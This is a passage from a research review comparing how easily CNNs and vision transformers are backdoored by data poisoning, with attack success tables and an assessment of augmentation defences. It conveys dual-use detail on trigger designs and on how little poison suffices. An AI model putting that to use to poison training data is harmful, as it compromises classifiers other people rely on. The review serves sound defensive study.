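The clearest evidence that transformers are harder to backdoor comes from Checkerboard, an attack that needs very few altered images. With 20 altered images in the CIFAR-10 training set, it had an ASR of 89–99% on four CNNs but only 36–50% on two transformers. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks instead, the ASR on one transformer was within a few points of the ASR on two CNNs. In other work from 2026, small ViTs did not learn a trigger at all at a poisoning rate of 1% but learned it almost perfectly at 10%. These results fit the view that some transformers need more poisoned images than CNNs do, but there is little sign that they resist an attacker who can poison enough of them.

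### Twenty altered images on CIFAR-10

The Checkerboard attack is clean-label. Its trigger covers the whole image, making alternate pixels lighter and darker by at most 10 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. *Checkerboard* tested it on six networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The CNNs include MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, and DenseNet-121, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The two transformers are ViT-Small and CCT (compact convolutional transformer), which uses convolutional filters to prepare its tokens and was designed for small datasets. The figures are averages over five training runs, and the ASR excludes images of the target class.

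| Network | Type | Altered images | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | ASR with the trigger doubled in strength at test time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 20 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 99.99 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 20 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 99.99 |
| VGG16 | CNN | 20 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 99.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | CNN | 20 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 98.8 |
| CCT | transformer | 20 | 88.4 | 50.2 | 89.3 |
| CCT | transformer | 100 | 88.4 | 76.1 | 99.9 |
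| ViT-Small | transformer | 20 | 83.8 | 35.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-Small | transformer | 100 | 83.7 | 53.6 | 94.6 |

Even with five times as much poison, neither transformer reached the ASR of the weakest CNN. The paper also reports that a single altered image gave an ASR of 74.4% on ResNet-18, which is higher than ViT-Small's ASR with a hundred altered images.

The last column shows that the transformers had learned something about the trigger. An attacker who planted 100 faint images and then used a trigger twice as strong would succeed on almost 95% of images with ViT-Small. The resistance in this experiment is therefore mostly to a faint trigger learned from very few examples.

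The checkerboard trigger strengthens the comparison because it is fixed in advance, so it gives neither family the advantage that a trigger computed from a particular network might. Many recent attacks use computed triggers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, for example, plant a separate faint trigger for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compute those triggers by checking how a pretrained ResNet-18 responds to them. Their attack had an ASR of up to 91.3% on ResNets at a poisoning rate of 0.16% of the whole set, or about two altered images per class. A trigger fitted to one CNN may work better on other CNNs than on a transformer. If such an attack did worse on a ViT, the cause might be poor transfer of the trigger, and the same ViT might be quite vulnerable to a trigger computed from another transformer.

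The checkerboard trigger could still favour CNNs for some other reason, and a test of six networks with one trigger can't rule that out. Small changes to the pattern matter a great deal even within one network. When the researchers enlarged the squares from one pixel to 2×2 pixels, the ASR on ResNet-18 fell from 95.7% to 33.9%. A 3×3 filter can match a one-pixel checkerboard directly, which might help a CNN. But the pattern also looks the same in every patch of a ViT if the patches are an even number of pixels wide, so the ViT's first layer could in principle detect it just as easily.

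Yuan and colleagues found that their faintest overlay worked on the ResNets and mostly failed on the DeiTs, which gives some independent support for a difference between the architectures when the trigger is faint and covers the whole image. But those networks were pretrained and received far more poisoned data, and neither result is much evidence about patch triggers.

### Is a small ViT on CIFAR-10 a fair test?

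One objection is that the ViT-Small in this experiment was a poor classifier, with clean accuracy almost 11 points below ResNet-18's. A network of any architecture that fails to learn much of the ordinary task may fail to learn the trigger for the same reasons. Pretrained ViTs do far better on the same images, so few people would choose to use this one. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* examined twelve successfully backdoored ViT-B/16 models on CIFAR-10, and their clean accuracy averaged 95.4%, about the same as DenseNet-121's.

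The training recipe makes this more plausible. The only recipe *Checkerboard* gives for training from scratch is 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with an initial learning rate of 0.1, which is typical for a ResNet. Transformers usually train with AdamW at a much lower learning rate, and often for longer. The same paper used AdamW and a learning rate of 0.0001 to fine-tune pretrained networks. So the from-scratch experiment may have put the transformers at a disadvantage both by giving them too little data and by using settings chosen for CNNs.

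The objection is strong for ViT-Small but weaker for CCT, whose design suits datasets of this size. CCT reached 88.4% clean accuracy, yet its ASR with 20 altered images was only 50.2%. ViT-Small still classified more than four in five clean images correctly, so its low ASR is not simply the result of having learned nothing. Anyone who trains a small ViT from scratch on a small dataset can expect some resistance to this attack, although they also lose 11 points of accuracy. The most direct test would be to fine-tune a pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10 with the same 20 altered images.

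### Do better classifiers learn backdoors better?

*Checkerboard* suggests an explanation close to the objection. Transformers tend to need more data than CNNs when they start from random weights, so 50,000 small images may be too few for them to learn either the classes or the trigger well. On this account, networks that learn the clean task better also learn the backdoor better, and the six networks do rank in the same order on both measures.

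That order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks form two clusters. The four CNNs have clean accuracies between 92.7% and 95.5%, and both transformers are well below that range. A straight line fitted to the CNNs predicts an ASR of about 76% for CCT and 62% for ViT-Small. Both transformers had lower ASRs than predicted, which would make them harder to backdoor than their accuracy implies. But an S-shaped curve, which cannot go above 100%, also fits the CNNs, and it predicts only about 24% and 1%. On that curve, the transformers look easier to backdoor than their accuracy implies. The CNNs' accuracies are too close together to show which curve is right.

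The explanation is also slightly surprising for a clean-label attack, because Turner and colleagues strengthened theirs by making the altered images harder to recognise. By that logic, a network that is bad at recognising the target class should rely more on the trigger. Perhaps both effects exist, but with only 20 examples the difficulty of learning anything outweighs the greater reliance on the trigger.

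Other experiments show the opposite pattern, with a higher ASR in the less accurate network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* attached a shallow two-layer branch to a CNN and trained the two together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Under five different attacks, the branch had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the main network in the first few epochs. The paper attributes this to triggered images sharing one simple pattern that a shallow network can learn quickly, while ordinary classes contain varied and complex patterns that need a deep network. Clean accuracy also predicted ASR poorly among the seven ImageNet networks that Subramanya and colleagues compared.

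The amount of poison may explain some of this disagreement. The paper's default poisoning rate is 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 images for Checkerboard. A weak network may easily learn a simple trigger from thousands of examples but struggle to learn it from 20. ViT-Small's results fit this explanation, since its ASR rose by 18 points with the extra poison while its clean accuracy hardly changed.

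### Fine-tuned networks

*Checkerboard* also tested three networks with pretrained ImageNet weights. The researchers altered 520 images in IN-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which was 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. They then fine-tuned all the weights on this data. They used a stronger trigger, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | ASR, trigger 1.25 times as strong at test time (%) | ASR, trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time (%) |
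|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 83.2 | 84.5 | 93.3 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 80.9 | 82.1 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 81.0 | 79.2 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Swin-T and ResNet-50 had almost the same clean accuracy, and their ASRs differed by only 3 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that the two families are about equally vulnerable. It is more informative than a comparison in which every ASR is close to 100%, because small changes in the amount of poison had large effects at this level. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same dataset, increasing the altered images from 460 to 520 raised the ASR from 59.2% to 83.8%. If the fine-tuned networks respond at all similarly, a 3-point gap corresponds to fewer than ten altered images, and a transformer that needed substantially more poison would have trailed by much more.

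Swin-T still had the lowest ASR at every trigger strength, and the gap to ResNet-50 grew to more than 5 points with the stronger triggers. The paper reports averages of five runs without their spread, so it is hard to tell whether the 3-point difference is meaningful.

The two experiments don't establish that pretraining removes the transformers' resistance, because they have no network in common. The from-scratch test used ViT-Small and CCT, while the fine-tuning test used Swin-T, whose design is closer to a CNN's. A plain ViT might have given a different result, since plain ViTs were harder to backdoor than Swin-T in *Poisoning the Pixels*. The dataset, the trigger strength and the share of the target class also changed between the two experiments. The 100 classes in the fine-tuning test were also part of the original ImageNet training, so the networks were continuing a task they had already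 been trained on.

### Vision transformers at low poisoning rates

The failures at a 1% poisoning rate mentioned earlier depend heavily on the size of the network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* fine-tuned three ViTs on ImageNet with the BadNets patch. All three have twelve layers, but their token vectors contain 192, 384 and 768 numbers.

| Network | Clean accuracy at the 1% rate (%) | ASR at the 1% rate (%) | ASR at the 10% rate (%) |
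|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 71.2 | 0.19 | 97.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.1 | 0.15 | 98.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

At the 1% rate, the two smaller networks did not learn the trigger, while the largest learned it almost perfectly. Yuan and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change between the 1% and 2% rates when they tried the white patch on DeiT-T. In these cases, a transformer learned the patch either almost fully or hardly at all.

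At the 1% poisoning rate, models with higher clean accuracy learned the backdoor better, but accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. ViT-S/16 was less than 3 points behind ViT-B/16 on clean images but 97 points behind on triggered ones. At the 10% rate, clean accuracy and backdoor success were no longer related. The results show that small ViTs can need a lot of poison, but the test included no CNN, so it is unclear whether one would have needed less.

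Results from public models are less abrupt. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* used 48 ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, covering several attacks, three datasets and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Thirty-three had an ASR of at least 90%, averaging 97.7%, so the weak models at the 1% rate mentioned earlier were a minority. The study excluded another attack, which uses a smooth pattern without fine detail as its trigger, because its ASR on the available ViTs was always below 5%.

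The BadNets patch was one of the weaker triggers on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of 39.5% at the 1% rate, 78.7% at 5% and 85.8% at 10%. The Blended overlay reached 99.5% at 5%. This fits poorly with the theory that transformers are vulnerable because a few patches can dominate their attention, since a trigger confined to a few patches did much worse than one spread over all of them. The square's position could be partly responsible, because it may have straddled several of the ViT's patches, as in the less successful placement that Yuan and colleagues tested.

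*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a BadNets ASR of 100% for a CNN, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 at a 10% poisoning rate. The ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 81.5% for the BackdoorBench ViT at a 5% rate. In this comparison, the less accurate classifier was easier to backdoor. However, the two papers trained their networks differently and probably presented the trigger at different sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

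Training time also matters. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* fine-tuned its own DeiT-S and Swin-S models at a 10% poisoning rate, using 5 epochs for BadNets and 20 for WaNet to get sufficiently high attack success rates. A study that stopped both attacks after 5 epochs might have concluded that transformers resist warping triggers.

### When both families are close to 100%

At high poisoning rates, the difference between CNNs and transformers often disappears. All three ViTs above had ASRs of 97–98% at the 10% rate, and the same paper reports 99.9–100% for BadNets on several CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. The white-patch results of Yuan and colleagues were also close. These results show that neither architecture prevents a backdoor, but they are less useful for ranking the two. When an attack succeeds on nearly every image, we can't tell whether one network would have learned the trigger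 from a tenth as many poisoned images.

An attacker who can relabel images may be able to overcome a network's resistance by poisoning more of them. A clean-label attacker can poison only images of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of the training set on ImageNet. That attacker might be unable to backdoor a network that needs several times as much poison, unless the trigger is as easy to learn as the Checkerboard trigger was for the CNNs.

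## Which experimental choices decide the ranking of architectures

Studies that rank CNNs and transformers differ in many experimental choices besides architecture, and some of these can reverse a ranking by themselves. In the 2025 review of defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues, the same ViT on the same dataset had the highest ASR of four networks under one attack and the lowest under another. The poisoning rate probably matters about as much as the trigger, since networks whose ASRs differ widely at one rate often have similar ASRs at a higher one. The effects of training regime and model size are less certain, and there is little direct evidence about image size or source-specific attacks.

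### Training regime

Freezing the backbone makes the ranking depend partly on the pretraining. Training all the weights lets a network develop new features for the trigger, which should narrow the differences between architectures. In the BadNets tests of Subramanya and colleagues, the gap between ViT-Small and ResMLP was much smaller when both were trained from scratch.

The most detailed evidence on CNNs comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, starting from four pretrained CNNs (VGG-19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and AlexNet). They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side. All the attacks used dirty labels and poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the whole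 training set. Most used a BadNets square in one of three sizes, five positions and three colours. The others used WaNet or SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. Each setting had five training runs.

For three of the networks, the researchers trained only the final layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale values throughout the network. When they trained only the last layer of AlexNet, its attack success rate was nearly 0%. They then unfroze more layers one at a time, and the backdoor began to work only once all three fully connected layers could change. They used that setting for the rest of the study, but AlexNet was still the most robust network on all three datasets.

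Abad, Tajalli and colleagues suspect, but say they are not certain, that dropout is responsible. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and does nothing once the classifier is in use. AlexNet and VGG-19 have almost the same three final layers, but AlexNet's first dropout layer acts directly on the output of the convolutional part, while VGG-19's dropout comes after the fully connected layers. Moving the dropout layer and repeating the attack would test this explanation.

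Another possible explanation for AlexNet's near-zero attack success rate is that it has no batch-normalization layers. With its backbone frozen, AlexNet could change only its final layer, while the other networks could also adjust their batch-normalization layers at many depths. This doesn't explain why AlexNet stayed robust after the backbone was unfrozen, when it had far more trainable weights than the others.

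The paper concludes that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from unfreezing parts of AlexNet and trained no network from scratch. If it is true, the common practice of training CNNs from scratch and fine-tuning ViTs would make CNNs look more vulnerable than they are. But training from scratch doesn't always help the attacker, since the transformers trained from scratch in *Checkerboard* learned both the classes and the trigger poorly. To isolate the effect of the training method, an experimenter would have to use the same poisoned data to train the same CNN and the same ViT both from scratch and by fine-tuning.

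### Trigger size and type

The main finding of Abad, Tajalli and colleagues is that trigger size affects ASR more than the poisoning rate does. Their squares measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, so the largest had four times the area of the smallest. The highest poisoning rate was also four times the lowest, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. In one setting with a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% raised ResNet-152's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. In another, a larger square raised GoogLeNet's ASR from around 10% to more than 80%. (Their formula appears to include images of the target class, so 10% on a ten-class dataset probably means no working backdoor.)

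The two factors also interact. The poisoning rate made little difference with the largest square but could change the ASR drastically with the smallest. The finding therefore applies to the ranges tested, and the poisoning rate might matter more for an attacker who can alter only 0.05% of the images.

Effects this large make it hard to compare architectures. On a 128-pixel image, the 6% and 8% squares differ by about 2.5 pixels a side. That change moved one network's ASR by more than 50 points, compared with the 17-point gap that Subramanya and colleagues found between transformers and CNNs. Two papers that both report "BadNets" results may therefore disagree only because their squares differ slightly in size.

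The type of trigger can also reverse the ranking within a single study. Abad, Krček and colleagues attacked four networks on three datasets before testing any defences. The table gives their average results, presumably over poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They ran Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a computed trigger, at fewer rates.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | BadNets ASR (%) | Blended ASR (%) | WaNet ASR (%) | Narcissus ASR (%) |
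|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 56.4 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | ViT-B/16 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 54.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 79.1 | 99.3 | 49.6 | 45.3 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.9 | 97.4 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 72.4 | 98.0 | 37.0 | 34.2 | 61.3 |
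| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | DenseNet-121 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 89.8 | 68.1 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18 | 57.7 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 49.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | VGG-19 | 67.7 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 49.1 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 90.8 | 47.9 | 0.2 |

On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 was by far the easiest network to backdoor with Blended and the hardest with Narcissus. With BadNets, the four networks were within 2 points of each other. A researcher who used only one of these attacks could have reported that transformers are more vulnerable, less vulnerable or no different. The CNNs also varied widely. With WaNet on MNIST, two had an ASR above 99%, while ResNet-18 was at 56%, close to the ViT. AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single computed pattern, exceeded 95% on every network on CIFAR-100 but stayed below 6% on the other two datasets.

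The Blended result is less impressive than it looks. The attack reduced the CNNs' clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 10 to 18 points but not the ViT's, so some of the CNN runs may have trained badly. An average ASR of 50% could also come from a mixture of complete successes and complete failures. On ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 57.7% without an attack and 64 to 65% with one. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved it by that much, so the runs probably differed in some other way, and gaps of a few points in this table mean little.

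The ViT's clean accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-100 also suggests that it started from pretrained weights, because a ViT of this size does much worse when trained from scratch on 50,000 images. ResNet-18's 76.9% is typical of training from scratch. If so, the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training regime.

Computed triggers can also change the ranking, because they may transfer poorly from one kind of network to another. Lin and colleagues computed triggers with a pretrained CNN. The triggers had an ASR of 79.4% on ResNet-50 at a poisoning rate of 0.16% of the whole set, and 75.4% on a ViT at 0.62%, almost four times as much poisoned data. The researchers conclude that the triggers transfer well to other CNNs but only partially to the ViT. A fair test would also compute triggers with a transformer and try both kinds of trigger on both kinds of network.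 The low ASR for Narcissus on the ViT may have the same cause, since that attack also computes its trigger with a stand-in network.

Fixed triggers such as the BadNets square avoid this problem, and the differences between architectures are then often small. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan and colleagues, 2022) compared several ViTs and CNNs under BadNets and WaNet, and describes BadNets as seeming "even slightly more successful" on the ViTs. But even a fixed square can favour one architecture family, as Yuan and colleagues showed by moving a square off the ViT's patch grid.

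### Poisoning rate

A network's ASR often rises steeply over a narrow range of poisoning rates. Suppose that network A learns a trigger at a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, and network B at about 1.5%. At 0.2%, the attack fails on both. At 1%, it succeeds on A and fails on B, which makes B look immune. At 5%, it succeeds on both, and they look identical. Only the test at 1% shows that A is easier to backdoor, and it greatly exaggerates the difference.

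Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found this pattern among CNNs. At a rate of 0.5%, VGG-19 had a higher ASR than the other three networks, but ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet reached similar ASRs as the rate increased. Other researchers found abrupt jumps in small transformers between rates of 1% and 10%, which suggests that the pattern also holds across architecture families.

The trigger also determines which poisoning rates are informative. At 2% of the whole set, the highest rate in the 2023 study, BadNets reached an ASR of 99%, SSBA 90% and WaNet 59%. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. A rate of 2% may be too high to show differences between networks when the trigger is a patch, as in BadNets, and too low to give a clear result with WaNet.

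Clean-label attacks can poison only images from the target class, which narrows the range further. On ImageNet-1K, Abad, Krček and colleagues could not match the poisoning rates of the other attacks even by altering every image in that class. This may be why Narcissus, a clean-label attack, failed on every network there, so those results provide little evidence about which architecture resists it best.

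### Dataset and image size

The dataset can affect the ranking by changing how well a trigger stands out. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found that squares in the middle of the image worked poorly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 unless they were large. On Tiny ImageNet, squares in the middle worked and those in the corners mostly failed. They suggest this is because objects are usually centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not in Tiny ImageNet. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images also did badly because the background there is already black.

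A trigger's position may affect CNNs and ViTs differently. A ViT has positional encodings and a patch grid, but Abad, Tajalli and colleagues conclude that CNNs sometimes learn a trigger's absolute position too. A study that places the trigger only in the bottom right corner could therefore favour CNNs on one dataset and ViTs on another.

Image size is harder to assess because each dataset in the 2023 study had its own, so the results don't show whether the pictures or their resolution made the difference. Studies that give a CNN 32-pixel images and enlarge the same images to 224 pixels for a ViT have a worse problem, because resolution then changes along with architecture. Experimenters could avoid this by enlarging the images to 224 pixels for both networks and then adding the trigger. They could repeat the test at other image sizes to measure the effect of resolution.

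### Model size

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues attribute VGG-19's vulnerability to its size, arguing that a network with more neurons has more capacity to memorise an unusual pattern from a few examples. Lachnit and Karame (2025) offer some support in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and a backdoor from one participant can fade as the others continue training. In one of their settings, the backdoor was stronger and lasted longer in a VGG network with 20 million weights than in MobileNetV2, which has 3.5 million, or the still smaller ResNet20. They think the larger network forgot the backdoor more slowly because it could hold both the ordinary task and the backdoor. But these networks also differ in design, and forgetting matters much less in ordinary data poisoning,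 where the altered images stay in the training set throughout.

AlexNet is a problem for this explanation. With its three fully connected layers unfrozen, it had about 55 million trainable weights for a ten-class task, while VGG-19 had about 41,000 in its final layer, plus those in batch normalization. If the number of trainable weights determined vulnerability, AlexNet should have been the easiest network to backdoor. VGG-19 was also not consistently the most vulnerable network in the 2025 review, and it had the lowest ASR of all four networks on CIFAR-100 with both Blended and WaNet.

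Comparing models of the same design gives better evidence about the effect of size. Of the three ViTs that differed mainly in the length of their token vectors, only the largest learned the BadNets patch at a 1% poisoning rate, but all three learned it at 10%, so size seems to matter most when little of the training data is poisoned. By contrast, ResNet18 and ResNet50 had almost the same average ASR in the frozen-backbone experiment of Subramanya and colleagues. Comparing a small ViT with a large CNN, or the reverse, could easily make an effect of size look like an effect of architecture.

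### One source class or all of them

Subramanya and colleagues measured source-specific ASR, which could rank networks differently from the more common all-to-one ASR. A network might easily misclassify triggered unicycles as partridges because its representations of the two classes are already somewhat similar, yet resist the same trigger on most other classes. That network would look highly vulnerable when measured by source-specific ASR on this pair, but not by all-to-one ASR.

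Source-specific results are also noisier. With 50 validation images per class, an ASR of 60% for a single pair of classes has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

from the choice of test images alone. Averaging over ten pairs reduces this to about 2 points. An all-to-one test on the same dataset uses nearly 50,000 images, which makes this error negligible.

Subramanya and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they used five source classes instead of one. The ASR fell by about 11 points for ViT-Base and 6 for ResMLP, and their order stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring, but five classes are far from all of them, and neither network is a CNN. Training the networks once and reporting both kinds of ASR would take almost no extra work.

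### Are better classifiers easier to backdoor?

*Checkerboard* suggests that more accurate classifiers also learn backdoors better, but results from other papers often don't fit this claim. If it were true, many apparent differences between architectures would really be differences in accuracy.

In the ImageNet comparison by Subramanya and colleagues, VGG16 was less accurate than ResNet50 but had a higher ASR under two of the three attacks. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where VGG-19 was easier to backdoor than ResNet-152, which had the best clean accuracy (96.9%, compared with 93.0% for VGG-19). AlexNet better fits the claim that more accurate models are easier to backdoor, since it had both the lowest accuracy (85.2%) and the lowest ASR. On Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy was only 21.7%, so its robustness there would have no practical value.

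In the 2025 review, clean accuracy doesn't consistently predict ASR. With Blended on ImageNet-1K, the four networks rank in the same order by ASR as by clean accuracy. With WaNet on the same dataset and Narcissus on CIFAR-100, the ViT was the most accurate network and had the lowest ASR. Clean accuracy therefore can't replace a direct measurement of vulnerability. Comparisons should still control for it, because a network that has barely learned the task poorly represents its family.

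### Inconsistent set-ups

Combining results from different papers does little to solve these problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues found that papers on defences often use arbitrary poisoning rates and that many don't report how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. Only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. Most papers tested one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet.

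Results after a defence can't fill the gap, because defences also work better on some architectures than on others. In the same review, many defences preserved the CNNs' clean accuracy on MNIST but severely reduced the ViT's. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 ways of removing backdoors from four CNNs, in more than 122,000 experiments, and found large differences even among these networks. Two of the pruning methods, which remove suspicious parts of a network, left a noticeably higher median ASR on MobileNetV3 than on the others. This comparison includes no transformers, and it measures how well a defence suits a network, not how easily the network learned the trigger.

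### A comparison that would settle the ranking

A decisive experiment would train convolutional networks and transformers on the same images, with the same trigger at the same resolution, the same training regime, and the same augmentation in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The networks would also need similar clean accuracy, which experimenters could get by choosing model sizes that perform about equally well. Training the better network for less time would be a worse way to match accuracy, since shorter training may also weaken the backdoor.

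The experimenters would test poisoning rates ranging from ones that have almost no effect to ones that give almost complete success, and plot ASR against the rate for each network. They could then compare the rates at which the curves reach an ASR of 50%. If a CNN needed 0.2% poison and a ViT 0.6%, the ViT would need three times as much, and this result wouldn't depend on the choice of a single rate. Testing two CNNs and two transformers with three triggers, eight rates and five runs each would take 480 training runs, a small fraction of the number in the 2023 study.

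The fine-tuning test of ResNet-50 and Swin-T in *Checkerboard* is fairly close to this design, but it used only one poisoning rate and no plain ViT. If full curves showed that transformers reached every ASR at a lower poisoning rate than CNNs, then transformers would be easier to backdoor with that trigger. If the curves crossed, the ranking would depend on how many images the attacker can alter.

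## The case that strong augmentation weakens backdoors without costing accuracy

Augmentation would be an unusually easy defence against backdoors, because the victim doesn't need to know that an attack has happened and is probably using some augmentation already. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) found that CutMix reduced the ASR of a patch trigger from 100% to 36%, while clean accuracy rose from 85% to 94%. The drop in ASR was even larger in a repeat with more runs. This is good evidence that CutMix weakens small patch triggers in a clean-label attack, but the evidence for mixup and for other triggers is weaker. Most of the gain in accuracy came from undoing the attack's own damage.

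### CutMix and mixup against a small patch

Borgnia and colleagues added a 4×4-pixel patch to CIFAR-10 training images of one randomly chosen target class, then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. They measured the ASR on triggered test images of one other class. They patched all 5,000 images of the target class (10% of the training set) in one setting and 500 (1%) in the other. The images appear to keep their labels, which would make this a clean-label attack, although the paper doesn't call it one.

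The 2020 figures are averages over only four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, repeated the test with 20 runs and different pairs of classes.

| Share of target class altered | Augmentation | Clean accuracy, 4 runs (%) | ASR, 4 runs (%) | Clean accuracy, 20 runs (%) | ASR, 20 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | baseline | 85 | 100 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
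| 100% | mixup | 85 | 100 | 85.3 | 99.8 |
| 100% | CutMix | 94 | 36 | 94.2 | 14.1 |
| 10% | baseline | 94 | 57 | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| 10% | mixup | 95 | 42 | 94.4 | 23.9 |
| 10% | CutMix | 95 | 23 | 95.1 | 7.0 |

CutMix greatly reduced the ASR in both settings. Mixup made no difference when every image of the target class had the patch, but roughly halved the ASR in the larger test when only a tenth did. Both papers suggest that CutMix does better because it often cuts up or removes the patch, whereas mixup leaves it visible in the blended image. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), which studies training sets with few labels, also notes that mixing two images leaves the trigger pattern intact.

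The 9-point gain in accuracy is real, but it overstates what a victim would normally gain. If every bird in the training set has a patch, the network can recognise birds by the patch alone, and it then fails on ordinary birds. A network with 94% accuracy that began to fail on every image in one of its ten classes would score about 94% × 0.9 ≈ 85%, which is what the baseline scored. CutMix restored the lost class. With 10% of the class altered, the attack did not cause this loss, and CutMix raised accuracy by only about 1 point, which is a better estimate of the normal gain.

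The 10% setting is also more realistic, since a victim would probably notice that a classifier had stopped recognising one of its classes. CutMix reduced the ASR at that setting to 7.0%, which is low but still well above the 1% or less expected from a network without a backdoor.

CutMix also did better than two defences that try to find and remove the altered images before training. In the 20-run test with 10% of the class altered, those defences left the ASR at 48.3% and 44.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 and 5 points. But all of these results come from one CNN, one dataset and one kind of trigger. Neither paper repeated the test with dirty labels, which push the network much more strongly to learn the patch.

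### Random crops and flips

Ordinary augmentation may be enough against some clean-label attacks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several published attacks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. They ran 100 trials of each attack and checked whether the network misclassified one triggered image per trial, so their success rates are shares of trials, not of a large test set.

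Adding random crops, flips and normalisation (a rescaling of the pixel values) cut the success rate of the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues from 86% to 1%, and that of the hidden trigger attack from 69% to 11%. Crops and flips also made the networks much more accurate, a gain few defences match. With normalisation already in use, they raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.1% to 95.0% and MobileNetV2's from 82.0% to 93.4%.

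It is less clear how much of the fall in success came from augmentation obscuring the trigger. In the test of Turner's attack, the researchers added normalisation along with augmentation. The hidden trigger test already used normalisation, but in that attack the trigger never appears in the training images, so crops and flips cannot obscure it there. The researchers describe adding the augmentation during pretraining, so the backbone may instead have learned features that were harder to attack.

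Turner's attack was also fragile in other ways. Without any augmentation, replacing the patch with a different pattern of the same size cut its success from 86% to 2%. Halving the permitted distortion of the images cut it to 10%. An attack that fails after such small changes may not need strong augmentation to stop it, and its failure is weak evidence about sturdier attacks. *DP-InstaHide* also tested both attacks:

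| Attack | Baseline success (%) | With mixup (%) | With CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's clean-label attack | 65 | 25 | 15 |
| Hidden trigger attack | 60 | 20 | 10 |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so most of the standard errors are around 10 points. The baselines are much closer to the rates Schwarzschild and colleagues found without augmentation than to the rates they found with it. This suggests that the baseline networks were trained without crops and flips. If so, ordinary augmentation might have done about as well as mixup or CutMix.

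The patch experiment differs in that its baseline networks were probably already trained with crops and flips. With a tenth of the target class altered, they had a clean accuracy of about 94%, which a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 typically reaches only with both. If they were trained this way, ordinary augmentation left an attack success rate of 45.6%, and CutMix removed most of that.

Some attack designers also expect augmentation to be a problem. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) proposes an attack that changes training labels but not images. It lists as a limitation that complicated augmentation may severely disrupt the pattern the attack relies on.

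### Targeted poisoning without a trigger

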